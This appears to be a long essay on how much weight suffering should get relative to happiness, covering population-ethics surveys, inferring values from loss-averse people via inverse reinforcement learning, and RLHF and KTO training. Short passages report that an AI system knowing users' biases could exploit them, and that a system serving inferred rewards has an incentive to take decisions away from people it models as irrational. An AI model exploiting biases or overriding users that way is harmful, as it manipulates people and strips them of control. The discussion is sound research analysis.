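In the third row, a pain at 1 has a weight of 1 and a pain at 10 has a weight of 10, so the badness of the pain at 10 is 10 × 10 = 100. With a lexical threshold, the program compares pains above 8 first and considers everything else only to break a tie. With 50 happy people, a weight of 2 favours A, while the growing weight and the threshold favour B. With 1,000 happy people, only the threshold still favours B.

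A designer who counts all suffering double gives no priority to the worst suffering, because a constant weight has no effect when the choice is between pains. Suppose either one person will have a pain of 10 or twelve people will each have a pain of 1. The totals are −10 and −12 with a weight of 1, and −20 and −24 with a weight of 2, so the one person suffers in both cases. With the growing weight, the totals are −100 and −12, and the one person is spared. If there were 101 mild pains, that person would suffer under the growing weight too, but under the threshold they would be spared however many mild pains there were.

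### Pain that happiness can't outweigh

Karl Popper rejected the trade in outcome A altogether. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, quoted by Vinding, he wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". He argued that suffering is a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make a man who is doing well happier.

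In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit distinguished compensating someone for a burden from morally outweighing it. Only the person who bears a burden can be compensated for it, so other people's pleasure never compensates the sufferer, but it might still outweigh the burden morally. If a firework display delights 10,000 people and gives one resident a headache, she gets nothing in return, but most people would still allow the display, so Popper's rule seems too strict for small pains.

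It also seems to have a much worse consequence. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if reducing suffering is the only duty, someone able to kill everyone painlessly ought to do it. H. B. Acton answered by keeping happiness in the calculation and giving suffering more weight. Knutsson uses the name "weak negative utilitarianism" for a broad family of such views, including some that give happiness almost as much weight as suffering. Vinding adds that people who give priority to suffering can also value life, autonomy and the completion of projects. He notes that if only happiness and suffering count, and they count equally, killing everyone painfully would be justified if enough happy people could replace them. That is a fair reply to hedonists who use Smart's case, but it doesn't make Smart's conclusion easier to accept.

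On a more moderate view, happiness can outweigh any suffering except the worst. Tomasik would let happiness outweigh small pains, but he thinks it obvious that nobody should press a button that creates one tortured person and two people in equally intense bliss. *Against negative utilitarianism* objects that there is no natural place to draw a line between the two kinds of pain. Scalding water can cool a little at a time until it is only a slight inconvenience. On this view, a tiny difference in temperature would at some point have to separate a pain that no happiness can outweigh from one that enough happiness can.

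Tomasik draws the line at the point where the person in pain would no longer agree to continue for any future reward. But he admits that someone with nothing to gain might refuse even a pinprick. Someone in extreme pleasure might also accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, which would seem to justify the opposite rule.

Knutsson mentions that the jump can be avoided by letting each additional amount of happiness add less value. Suppose the first happy life is worth 50, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, so the total never reaches 100. Seven happy lives then outweigh a pain of −99, but no number of them outweighs a pain of −100, even though the badness of pain rises smoothly. The drawback is that 100 separate pains of −1 would also outweigh any amount of happiness, unless the badness of small pains levels off too.

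In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen argues from two principles that no amount of happiness can make up for certain terrible lives. The first is that some terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second is that adding any happy population is bad overall if enough lives that aren't worth living are added with it. Suppose a million slightly bad lives are enough to make adding a certain happy population bad. By the first principle, the terrible lives are worse than that million, so adding them with the same happy population should be worse still. The same reasoning applies to a happy population of any size. The argument assumes that if one group of lives is worse than another, it remains worse when the same happy people are added to both.

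Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these steps. They could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed number of terrible ones, but many people find that just as hard to believe. People who aren't pessimists can also accept lexical thresholds. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* uses one to deny that enough mediocre lives are better than any number of excellent ones, and applies the same approach to suffering.

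### Happiness as the absence of suffering

Epicurus held that the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain, and Arthur Schopenhauer thought that satisfying a wish only frees us from a want. Vinding describes modern versions of this idea. According to Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for change. Christoph Fehige holds that creating a preference and satisfying it does no good, though leaving it unsatisfied does harm. On these views, adding pleasure doesn't improve an hour in which someone is already perfectly content.

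Their main argument is that nothing is wrong with contentment, so a contented person has no problem for extra pleasure to solve. The obvious objection is that some pleasures come without a prior craving, such as an unexpected smell of bread. Vinding reports the reply that states that seem neutral usually contain unnoticed worry, boredom or stress, and that people mistake relief from these for a positive good. This may be true of many pleasures. But if someone says she was perfectly content before the smell and better off afterwards, a defender can always say that she overlooked some discomfort, so it is hard to see how anyone's report could count against the view.

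Shriver points out that damage to the ventral pallidum, a brain region, can leave people unable to feel pleasure, while other regions are central to the unpleasantness of pain. Pleasure is therefore a separate process, not just inactivity in the pain system. A follower of Epicurus could accept this and still deny that the process adds value to a life.

The same disagreement arises over whether to create new people. William MacAskill argues that any good argument for the badness of creating a miserable life would also support the goodness of creating a flourishing one. *Critique of MacAskill's Is It Good to Make Happy People?* replies that if suffering is a problem for the person who has it, but missing happiness is a problem for nobody, then creating a miserable life is bad and creating a flourishing one isn't good. This counterexample shows that MacAskill's claim is too strong, but it persuades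 only people who already accept that missing happiness isn't bad.

### Did evolution bias the judgment?

Some defenders of symmetry explain the opposing intuition away. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. One bad event can cost an animal more offspring than one good event can win.
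2. Natural selection therefore made animals feel and value suffering more strongly than pleasure.
3. Possible minds don't share this history, so the best possible pleasure should be as intense as the worst possible suffering.
4. Our intuition that suffering matters more reflects our ancestors' reproductive odds, and with fuller experience we would count the two equally.

Suppose a gazelle can expect four more offspring. If a lion kills it, it loses all four, while one mating gains it perhaps half an offspring on average, so the loss is eight times the gain. Selection could make a deadly injury feel eight times as intense as mating. The injury would then contain eight times as much suffering as the mating contains pleasure, so it would matter more even if equal amounts of suffering and pleasure matter equally. Or selection could make the two feel equally intense but lead the animal to treat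 the injury as eight times as important. Evolution would have distorted the animal's judgment only in this second case.

The difference in offspring is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the intuition is mistaken, but it may explain why human pains are so large. In his version of the argument, Carl Shulman accepts that the pain of deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of orgasm, and argues only that far more intense pleasures are possible. A program for human patients should therefore count their pains at their full measured size, whatever assumptions it uses for other minds.

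Vinding considers the objection to the first step that a very powerful man could have enough children to outweigh the loss from an early death. He rejects it because those children come from many separate events, while death is a single event. He finds the second step more doubtful, because animals may seek mates and food to relieve a craving rather than to gain a positive pleasure.

In his main reply, Vinding accepts for the sake of argument that suffering and happiness can be equally intense, and asks why they should then have equal value. He is right that discrediting an intuition that favours a weight of 2 doesn't support a weight of 1. Defenders of symmetry still need their own argument, such as Ord's appeal to the person's own scale. Vinding also cites people who compare a mild pain with a clearly more intense pleasure and still give the pain priority. A difference in intensity can't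 explain that judgment, but most of these people were already committed to giving suffering priority.

Finally, he argues that evolution may also bias us in the other direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes an "existence bias", a drive to go on living in almost any circumstances. Creatures with this drive would be reluctant to believe that their suffering outweighs the good in their lives. Nobody has measured which bias is stronger, so we have reason to distrust confident intuitions on both sides.

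### How laypeople trade happiness against suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans online to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some always have experiences like falling in love, and the rest always have experiences like torture. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Other participants imagined a world where everyone spends part of the time in each state, and said what percentage of the time would have to be happy. Two further studies varied how intense the happiness and suffering were. The last column of the table converts each average percentage into a ratio.

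| Study and comparison | Average share happy | Happy for each unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1a (474 people): love and torture, different people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| 1a: love and torture, within each life | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| 1b (356 people): extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| 1b: mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| 1b: extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| 1b: mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
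| 1c (278 people): equal and mild, different people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| 1c: equal and mild, within each life | 60.4% | 1.5 |

Torture is probably more intense than falling in love, so study 1a can't show whether people give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness. Study 1c therefore required participants to accept that the two experiences were equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would call the combination neutral. On average they still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51 per cent happiness, and 37 per cent of people answered 50 or 51, which amounts to equal weight. Only about 20 per cent gave those answers in the mild version of study 1b, which didn't spell out the equality. Part of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from beliefs about intensity.

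The answers in study 1b are hard to read as weights. Its scale ran from −100 to +100, with ±1 for very mild feelings. If participants took the scale literally and weighted both sides equally, one extremely happy person would balance 100 mildly unhappy ones, so a world with 1 per cent happy people would be about neutral. The average answer was 62 per cent, which implies a weight on suffering of about 160 relative to equal happiness. With mild happiness and extreme suffering, the world would be neutral at 99 per cent happy people. The average answer was 82 per cent, which implies a weight of about 0.05. People may have been reporting what sort of society they found acceptable instead of adding up feelings.

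The asymmetry also disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world. In study 2a, 157 people rated the change on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference. On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and an extremely unhappy person 3.08, about equally far from 4. Another 369 people gave similarly balanced answers, whether the world was empty or held 10 billion people with neutral happiness. These results suggest that most people don't consider creating a happy person neutral.

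When 789 people compared whole populations, however, they cared more about keeping unhappy populations small than about making happy ones large. They even preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. Some participants worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

### From survey answers to a verdict on the world

Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies these weights to the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The average rating is about 5.3. He treats 5 as neutral, so a life rated 3 contributes two units of suffering and a life rated 7 contributes two units of happiness. He then multiplies the suffering by a factor that falls from 3 at a rating of 0 to 1.5 at a rating of 4. After this weighting, suffering makes up 58.6 per cent of the total and happiness 41.4 per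 cent.

This result is fragile. Without weights, there are 97.3 units of happiness and 64.1 of suffering per 100 people, so a constant weight on suffering has to exceed about 1.52 to reverse the balance. The ratios from study 1c, the one that made the intensities equal, are 1.5 and 1.6, close to this threshold. If the neutral point were at step 4 instead of step 5, the weight would have to exceed 5.

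MacAskill argues that a life becomes worth living well below the middle of the ladder, perhaps at step 1 or 2. Contestabile replies that this zero differs from his own, which is the point where happiness and suffering balance, because people may prefer a life of moderate suffering to not existing. The distinction is sound, but he takes his weights from participants' answers about when it would be better for a world to exist than not.

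Contestabile also treats the ratios as measurements of how strong suffering feels, whereas Caviola and colleagues attribute them at least partly to moral evaluation. If he is right, he risks counting intensity twice, because people may already have considered how bad their lives feel when they chose a step on the ladder.

Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* summarizes two expert evaluations of the original studies. The evaluator Stijn Bruers noted that participants said only when a world becomes good, not when it becomes bad. A participant might think a world with between 25 and 75 per cent happy people is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. She would then want 75 per cent happy people before calling a world good, and 75 per cent unhappy people before calling it bad. Her answer to the first question would suggest that she gives suffering three times the weight of happiness,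 although she weighs them equally. Asking both questions would test this, but Reinstein found no follow-up study.

The other evaluator objected that an average of conflicting moral views may not match anyone's view, and that participants had to answer within a utilitarian framework they might reject. The ratio also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a pilot study that Contestabile reports, participants themselves decided whether to create a world, and the ratio rose to 100.

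Even a clear majority of people can endorse something they would reject on reflection. In one part of study 3d, 245 people compared a population of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with the same population plus another 1,000 people at −90. They tended to prefer the larger population because its average was higher. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether adding such unhappy people was good or bad, participants said it was bad. A commenter from the research team wrote under *The psychology of population ethics* that the project was mainly descriptive, and advised against simply accepting laypeople's intuitions. An AI system that learned from surveys like these how much weight to give suffering would also have to learn which answers people stand by.

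### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether Bruers's reversed question removes the asymmetry, and whether people still give pain extra weight after thinking through the consequences. Better measures of feeling could show how far the worst pains exceed the best pleasures, and where people place the neutral point. Experiments could also measure how much a pain disrupts what someone is trying to do. Each result would change how good or bad a system rates an outcome, or correct a claim about what people believe.

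None of them would show whether equal intensities have equal value, whether one person's joy can justify another's agony, or whether the absence of a pleasure that nobody misses is bad. Suppose researchers established that the worst pain is forty times as intense as the greatest pleasure. Someone who gives suffering the same weight as equally intense happiness should accept that finding, and so should someone who gives suffering twice the weight. But the first would conclude that it takes forty hours of the pleasure to balance an hour of the pain, and the second would conclude that it takes eighty.

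## Inferring values from people who may be loss averse

Someone's choices alone can't show whether she avoids pain because it is worse for her than an equal pleasure is good, or because she gives it too much weight when she chooses. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so a program that infers her values needs an assumption that doesn't come from her choices. Researchers have worked out why more data of the same kind doesn't help, and have tested, mostly on simulated people, how much worse the results are when the assumption is wrong.

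### A reward and a planner

The main technical approach to reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the inverse problem as recovering the reward function from an expert's demonstrations.

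People are not always good at getting what they want, so a program that infers a person's values from her behaviour has two unknowns. The reward, R, is how good or bad each outcome is for her. The planner, p, turns that reward into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write her behaviour as π = p(R).

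Suppose a friend offers Mira a boat trip that would give her 10 units of pleasure from sailing and 6 units of pain from seasickness, measured by felt intensity. She declines. One explanation is that a pain of 6 is only as bad as a pleasure of 6 is good, but her planner doubles the pain, so the trip scores 10 − 12 = −2. Another is that a pain of 6 really is twice as bad as a pleasure of 6 is good. Her planner then adds no extra weight to the pain, and the trip still scores −2.

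A program that accepts the first explanation and corrects the bias gets 10 − 6 = +4 and books the trip. If it accepts the second, it has no bias to correct, so it keeps the score of −2 and declines. A careless designer could apply both weights, by taking the 12 from a theory of welfare and then multiplying it by a λ of 2 estimated from Mira's choices. The trip would then score 10 − 24 = −14.

Watching Mira decide about more trips wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that she goes whenever the pleasure is more than twice the pain. Her choices reveal only the product of the two weights, which is 2. A welfare weight of 1.25 and a bias of 1.6 would give the same product. To decide about this trip, the program needs to know whether the welfare weight is above 10/6, or about 1.67, and it can't learn that from which trips she accepts and declines.

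### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, even for an observer who can already predict exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into her behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. Three trivial explanations always fit:

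- Mira values nothing, and her planner makes her act as she does regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the most rewarding action at each step.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the least rewarding action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The trivial pairs add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

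The last step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much people's judgments of rationality vary. The rest of the argument has the mild requirement that operations like "pick the largest" be short in the chosen programming language. This is needed because someone could always invent a language that makes a favourite explanation the shortest.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out one with every value reversed, because negating both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. If we reverse the explanation on which pain is truly twice as bad, Mira likes seasickness, dislikes sailing and reliably picks the option she likes less. The trip is then worth −10 + 12 = +2 to her, and she declines it. A program that accepted this explanation would predict all her refusals correctly, but it would try to make her seasick because it had inferred that she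 likes it.

The two sensible explanations of her refusal are about equally simple, since they differ only in whether the factor of 2 belongs to the planner or the reward. The trivial pair, in which she values whatever she does, is if anything simpler. A program that settled on that pair would reproduce her loss aversion without treating it as an error.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge one another's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which can't have been learned from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and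 take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Seeing whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner would help an observer, but only one who knew what each part of her reasoning referred to.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, turn such assumptions into algorithms. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The reversed explanation also satisfies this assumption, so they add one of two further assumptions.

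The first assumption is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the reversed explanation. But it also favours the view that Mira's pain is truly twice as bad, because on that view she makes no mistake. A designer who adopts the assumption for technical convenience therefore leans, without argument, toward treating her loss aversion as a reflection of her welfare.

The second is that the program already knows the true rewards in some tasks. This works for a game with fixed payoffs. Mira can report that her seasickness has an intensity of 6, but someone has to answer the philosophical question about welfare, which is whether a pain of 6 should count as 6 or 12. Evidence other than her choices, such as a comparison of how she expected to feel with how she felt, can show whether she misjudged the intensity.

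In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes looking for values in feelings instead of choices. He objects that economists' concept of preference ignores everything that happens inside the person. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, but it would be odd to conclude that they preferred fewer treats. He also relies on evidence that the brain has separate processes for wanting and liking. He suggests that human values are concepts a person has come to associate with reward, and that the good or bad feeling attached to each concept encodes how much the person values it.

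Charpentier and colleagues' participants expected equal gains and losses to feel equally strong but chose as if losses were worse. On Sotala's definition, the extra weight they gave to losses would be in their planners. But the feeling attached to a concept can itself be exaggerated. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any situation that could lead to an invitation. If Mira's dread of seasickness has spread in this way, his definition seems to count the dread among her values, even if the sickness is mild when it comes. He calls the focus on liking a preliminary conjecture.

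### What a wrong model of the person costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much the model of the planner matters. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and inferring it would require the assumptions they were testing.

A rational simulated person works out how good each situation is with the Bellman update. This sets the value of a state to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen, for the best available action. To make the person loss averse, Chan and colleagues pass each immediate reward through a function f:

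V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [f(r) + γV_i(s′)]

f(r) = log(1 + r), if r is zero or more

f(r) = −c log(1 + |r|), if r is less than zero

Here s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state with probability P, r is the reward for that step, γ is the discount on the future, and i counts the rounds of calculation. The factor c corresponds to λ. Without discounting, a trip that gives Mira a reward of 10 and then one of −6 scores 2.40 − 3.89 = −1.49 with c = 2, so she declines. With c = 1 it scores +0.45, so she goes. But if the designer enters the trip as a single net reward of +4, it scores +1.61 whatever c is. The prediction therefore depends on how the designer divides her life into steps.

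Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A program used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate from up to 30 observed actions. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate, so lower scores were better.

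The usual approach treats people as "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they make random errors but choose better options more often. When Chan and colleagues applied this model to people with systematic biases, the result could be worse than making no inference. A program that gives equal probability to 64 candidates for what a person values has a log loss of about 4.2. If it becomes nearly certain of a wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss rises to 6.9.

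Suppose, for example, that the trip is really worth +4 to Mira. In a standard version of the noisy model, she would refuse such a trip with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 per cent. Ten refusals in a row would then be practically impossible, so a program using this model infers from them that the trip is bad for her. Random errors would cancel out over time, but hers are all in the same direction, so each further refusal raises the probability the program assigns to this conclusion.

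Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they simulated, including plain noise, could improve inference if the program had the correct model of the irrationality. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged much the same way whatever her preferred speed, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, which made her preference easier to infer.

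The loss-averse bias was the exception, since it did not beat the rational person at any value of c. One possible reason is that the logarithm squeezes large rewards together, so people with different values behave more alike. The logarithm remains even at c = 1, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra weight on losses from the effect of this squeezing. Designers still have reason to account for loss aversion, because using the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between biases. In many cases, a program that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noise.

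### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, so that they would not have to choose a bias in advance. Their simulated people moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned.

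| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing about optimality; it learns planner and rewards together | 2.6% |
| The person is close to optimal; it learns planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Some rewards are known; it learns the planner from those first | 89.5% |

The 2.6 per cent is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without an assumption to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, the network found ones that were useless as guides to what the person wanted.

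Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. For a person who gave in to temptation, an exact planner that assumed she was rational earned 96.1 per cent, against 91.1 per cent for the network with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses outweigh the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks they had. That conclusion seems too strong for unpredictable people, because when the person was rational apart from random noise, the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent and the network 91.4 per cent. None of the simulated people was loss averse.

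No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, a tiny bias at exactly the actions the program observes can ruin the inference, though such a bias would have to be very contrived. The paper also shows that, under a smoothness condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

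In Mira's case, a small error in the assumed factor does not change the program's decision. Suppose she is indifferent between skipping a trip and taking it when it offers 12 units of pleasure along with the seasickness. A program that correctly assumes she counts pain double infers that the seasickness amounts to 12/2 = 6 units of pain. If it assumes a factor of 1.8, it infers about 6.7 and still books the original trip. It would decline that trip only if the assumed factor were below 1.2.

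Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play toward how people actually played.

But a designer can't check this kind of accuracy from behaviour alone. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by comparing what the person does with what the model predicts given her true reward. A model that assumes Mira has no bias fits all of her choices if it sets her pain at 12. If her pain is really 6, that model is badly wrong, but it will still predict her choices correctly. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, so their reassurance applies only after something other than her choices has settled which reward is hers.

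### Tests from 2026

These are early results, mostly from small simulated problems, and newer work has not removed the ambiguity. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied people who repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a biased person registers only half of its successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only actions cannot tell the two apart. In their simulations, several classifiers were right only half the time.

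An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell them apart. So a savings program that has access to its user's account can do this more easily than a medical program that can't observe its user's pain.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making the chosen option fail several times in a row. This exposed confirmation bias, because people who dismissed failures when they felt confident kept choosing the option after unbiased people had abandoned it. Separating the two groups reliably took 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues also proved that the same intervention can reveal nothing about a bias that works at a fixed rate. A constant weight on losses resembles such a bias, since it doesn't depend on what the person believes. But the proof covers misperceived outcomes, not overweighted ones, so it doesn't settle the case of loss aversion. The method is also unsuitable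 for real users, who would probably give up before the sixteenth failure. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether.

Other recent work changes different assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues had a language model give less weight to text ratings that looked biased. This raised the share of unbiased answers from 42.4 per cent in the untuned model to 67.6 per cent, though the researchers took their standard of an unbiased answer from existing datasets.

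### The danger of knowing someone's biases

A program needs a good estimate of Mira's bias to correct her choices, but another program could use the same estimate against her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only Mira's values has to offer her something she values to achieve its goal, while one that knows only her biases can exploit them and give her nothing in return.

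A simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day illustrates this. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that work on her irrationalities. Both sets equally affect the chance that she watches to the end, but she benefits only from a match with her preferences. When a system knew everything about its users and tried to maximize completed videos, they finished about 77 per cent of its recommendations, but their average reward was −2.4 compared with doing something else. When a system always chose the video they would like best, they finished only 46 per cent, but their average reward was about +3.

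Among the systems that maximized viewing, the one that started out knowing only the users' preferences did the least harm, though it did more as it learned their weaknesses. The simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, since Gorman and Armstrong specified that exploiting a bias never benefits anyone. The two systems with full knowledge also differed in their goals, so the goal matters at least as much as the knowledge.

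*AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) recommends that systems learn preferences labelled as preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of Chan and colleagues to model irrationality carefully. It is also hard to follow completely, because a program that learns directly that Mira's seasickness counts as 6, and then sees her decline the trip, can work out that she doubles the pain. The advice is more useful if it means that a system should learn what people value, and have the goal of serving it, before it gains much influence over them. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann warn, a system that serves someone's inferred reward has an incentive to take decisions away from her whenever it models her as irrational. A program that is sure the trip is worth +4 to Mira would do better by that measure if she had no say.

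### Signs that the inference has gone wrong

A program that counts the pain twice will predict that Mira is more cautious than she is. Her original refusal can't reveal this error, because scores of −2 and −14 both predict that she declines, but her choice about a more pleasant trip can. For a trip with 18 units of pleasure and the same seasickness, both sensible explanations give 18 − 12 = +6 and predict that she goes, while the program that applies both weights gets 18 − 24 = −6 and predicts that she declines. If Mira goes on trips with between 12 and 24 units of pleasure and the program keeps predicting that she'll decline, it has probably counted the pain twice. The designer can prevent this by recording whether each extra weight describes how bad the pain is or how Mira chooses. The program should use both kinds of weight to predict her choices, but only the first kind to decide what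 is good for her.

Another sign is that predictions fail when the reference point moves. Suppose Mira's friend has already booked the trip, and Mira now thinks of it as hers. If she is loss averse, she counts the 10 units of pleasure she would lose by cancelling as 20, which outweighs the 6 units of pain she would avoid, so she keeps the booking. If pain is truly twice as bad, the pain she would avoid counts as 12, which outweighs the 10 units of pleasure, so she cancels. If Mira is loss averse, a program that treats the whole factor of 2 as part of her welfare will correctly predict her refusals before the booking but wrongly predict that she will cancel afterwards. The model of Chan and colleagues would have the same problem, because it fixes the reference point at a reward of zero.

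If she cancels, ordinary loss aversion is unlikely, but she may still give pain too much weight in every choice, regardless of what she considers hers. If she keeps the booking, inertia could also be the cause, and the conflict with her earlier refusal doesn't by itself show which choice was the mistake.

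## How training on human feedback treats good and bad outcomes

Training on human feedback doesn't automatically make a language model give bad outcomes extra weight. The usual method learns only how much better one answer is than another, so it has no zero point between good and bad. Some newer methods have a zero point and a separate weight for bad answers, but developers mostly choose that weight to make training work well, not to match how much people mind a loss.

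### What comparisons can teach

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers from these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers with high scores without drifting too far from how it wrote before. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

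P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is an answer's score, and the logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the savings program can give advice that saves the woman £50, advice that changes nothing, or advice that costs her £50. Raters prefer the first to the second 75 per cent of the time, and the second to the third 90 per cent of the time. The gaps in score are then ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, so the scores could be 1.1, 0 and −2.2. They could also be 11.1, 10 and 7.8, which are all positive even though the last advice loses her money. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the scores are unique only up to an additive constant. *From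 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The constant doesn't affect the language model, because it raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

An asymmetry can enter only through the gaps in score. In the example, the gap for the harm is twice the gap for the benefit. If the language model could give her a tip that was equally likely to save or cost her £50, the tip's average score would be ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 2.2 = −0.55, so the model would learn to say nothing.

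But a gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much is at stake. If 99 per cent of raters prefer an answer to the same answer with a typo, the gap is 4.6, more than twice the gap for losing £50. Raters may also notice bad advice more easily than good advice. And the formula doesn't allow ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as its first limitation. A rater who thinks both answers are harmful still has to pick one, and the data will look the same as if she had thought both were good.

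The missing constant causes more trouble when raters judge a chain of reasoning step by step. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that it no longer simply cancels out, because each step leads to a new situation with its own arbitrary constant. They propose treating raters' preferences as judgments of regret, or how far a step falls short of the best one available. That gives raters a reference point, but it doesn't separate good from bad for the user, since advice that saves her £50 still falls short if other advice would have saved her £80.

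### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on prospect theory and named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs no comparisons, only a label for each answer saying whether it is desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It works like this:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference model.
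2. For each labelled answer, the program computes r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. If the answer has become twice as likely, r is 0.69, and if it has become half as likely, r is −0.69.
3. The program estimates a reference point, z₀, which is the average r of the answers that the model in training would now write. In practice it gets a rough estimate by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, and it replaces negative estimates with zero.
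4. The program gives each answer a value, v:

   v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)), if the answer is desirable

   v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)), if the answer is undesirable

5. Training changes the model to raise the average value.

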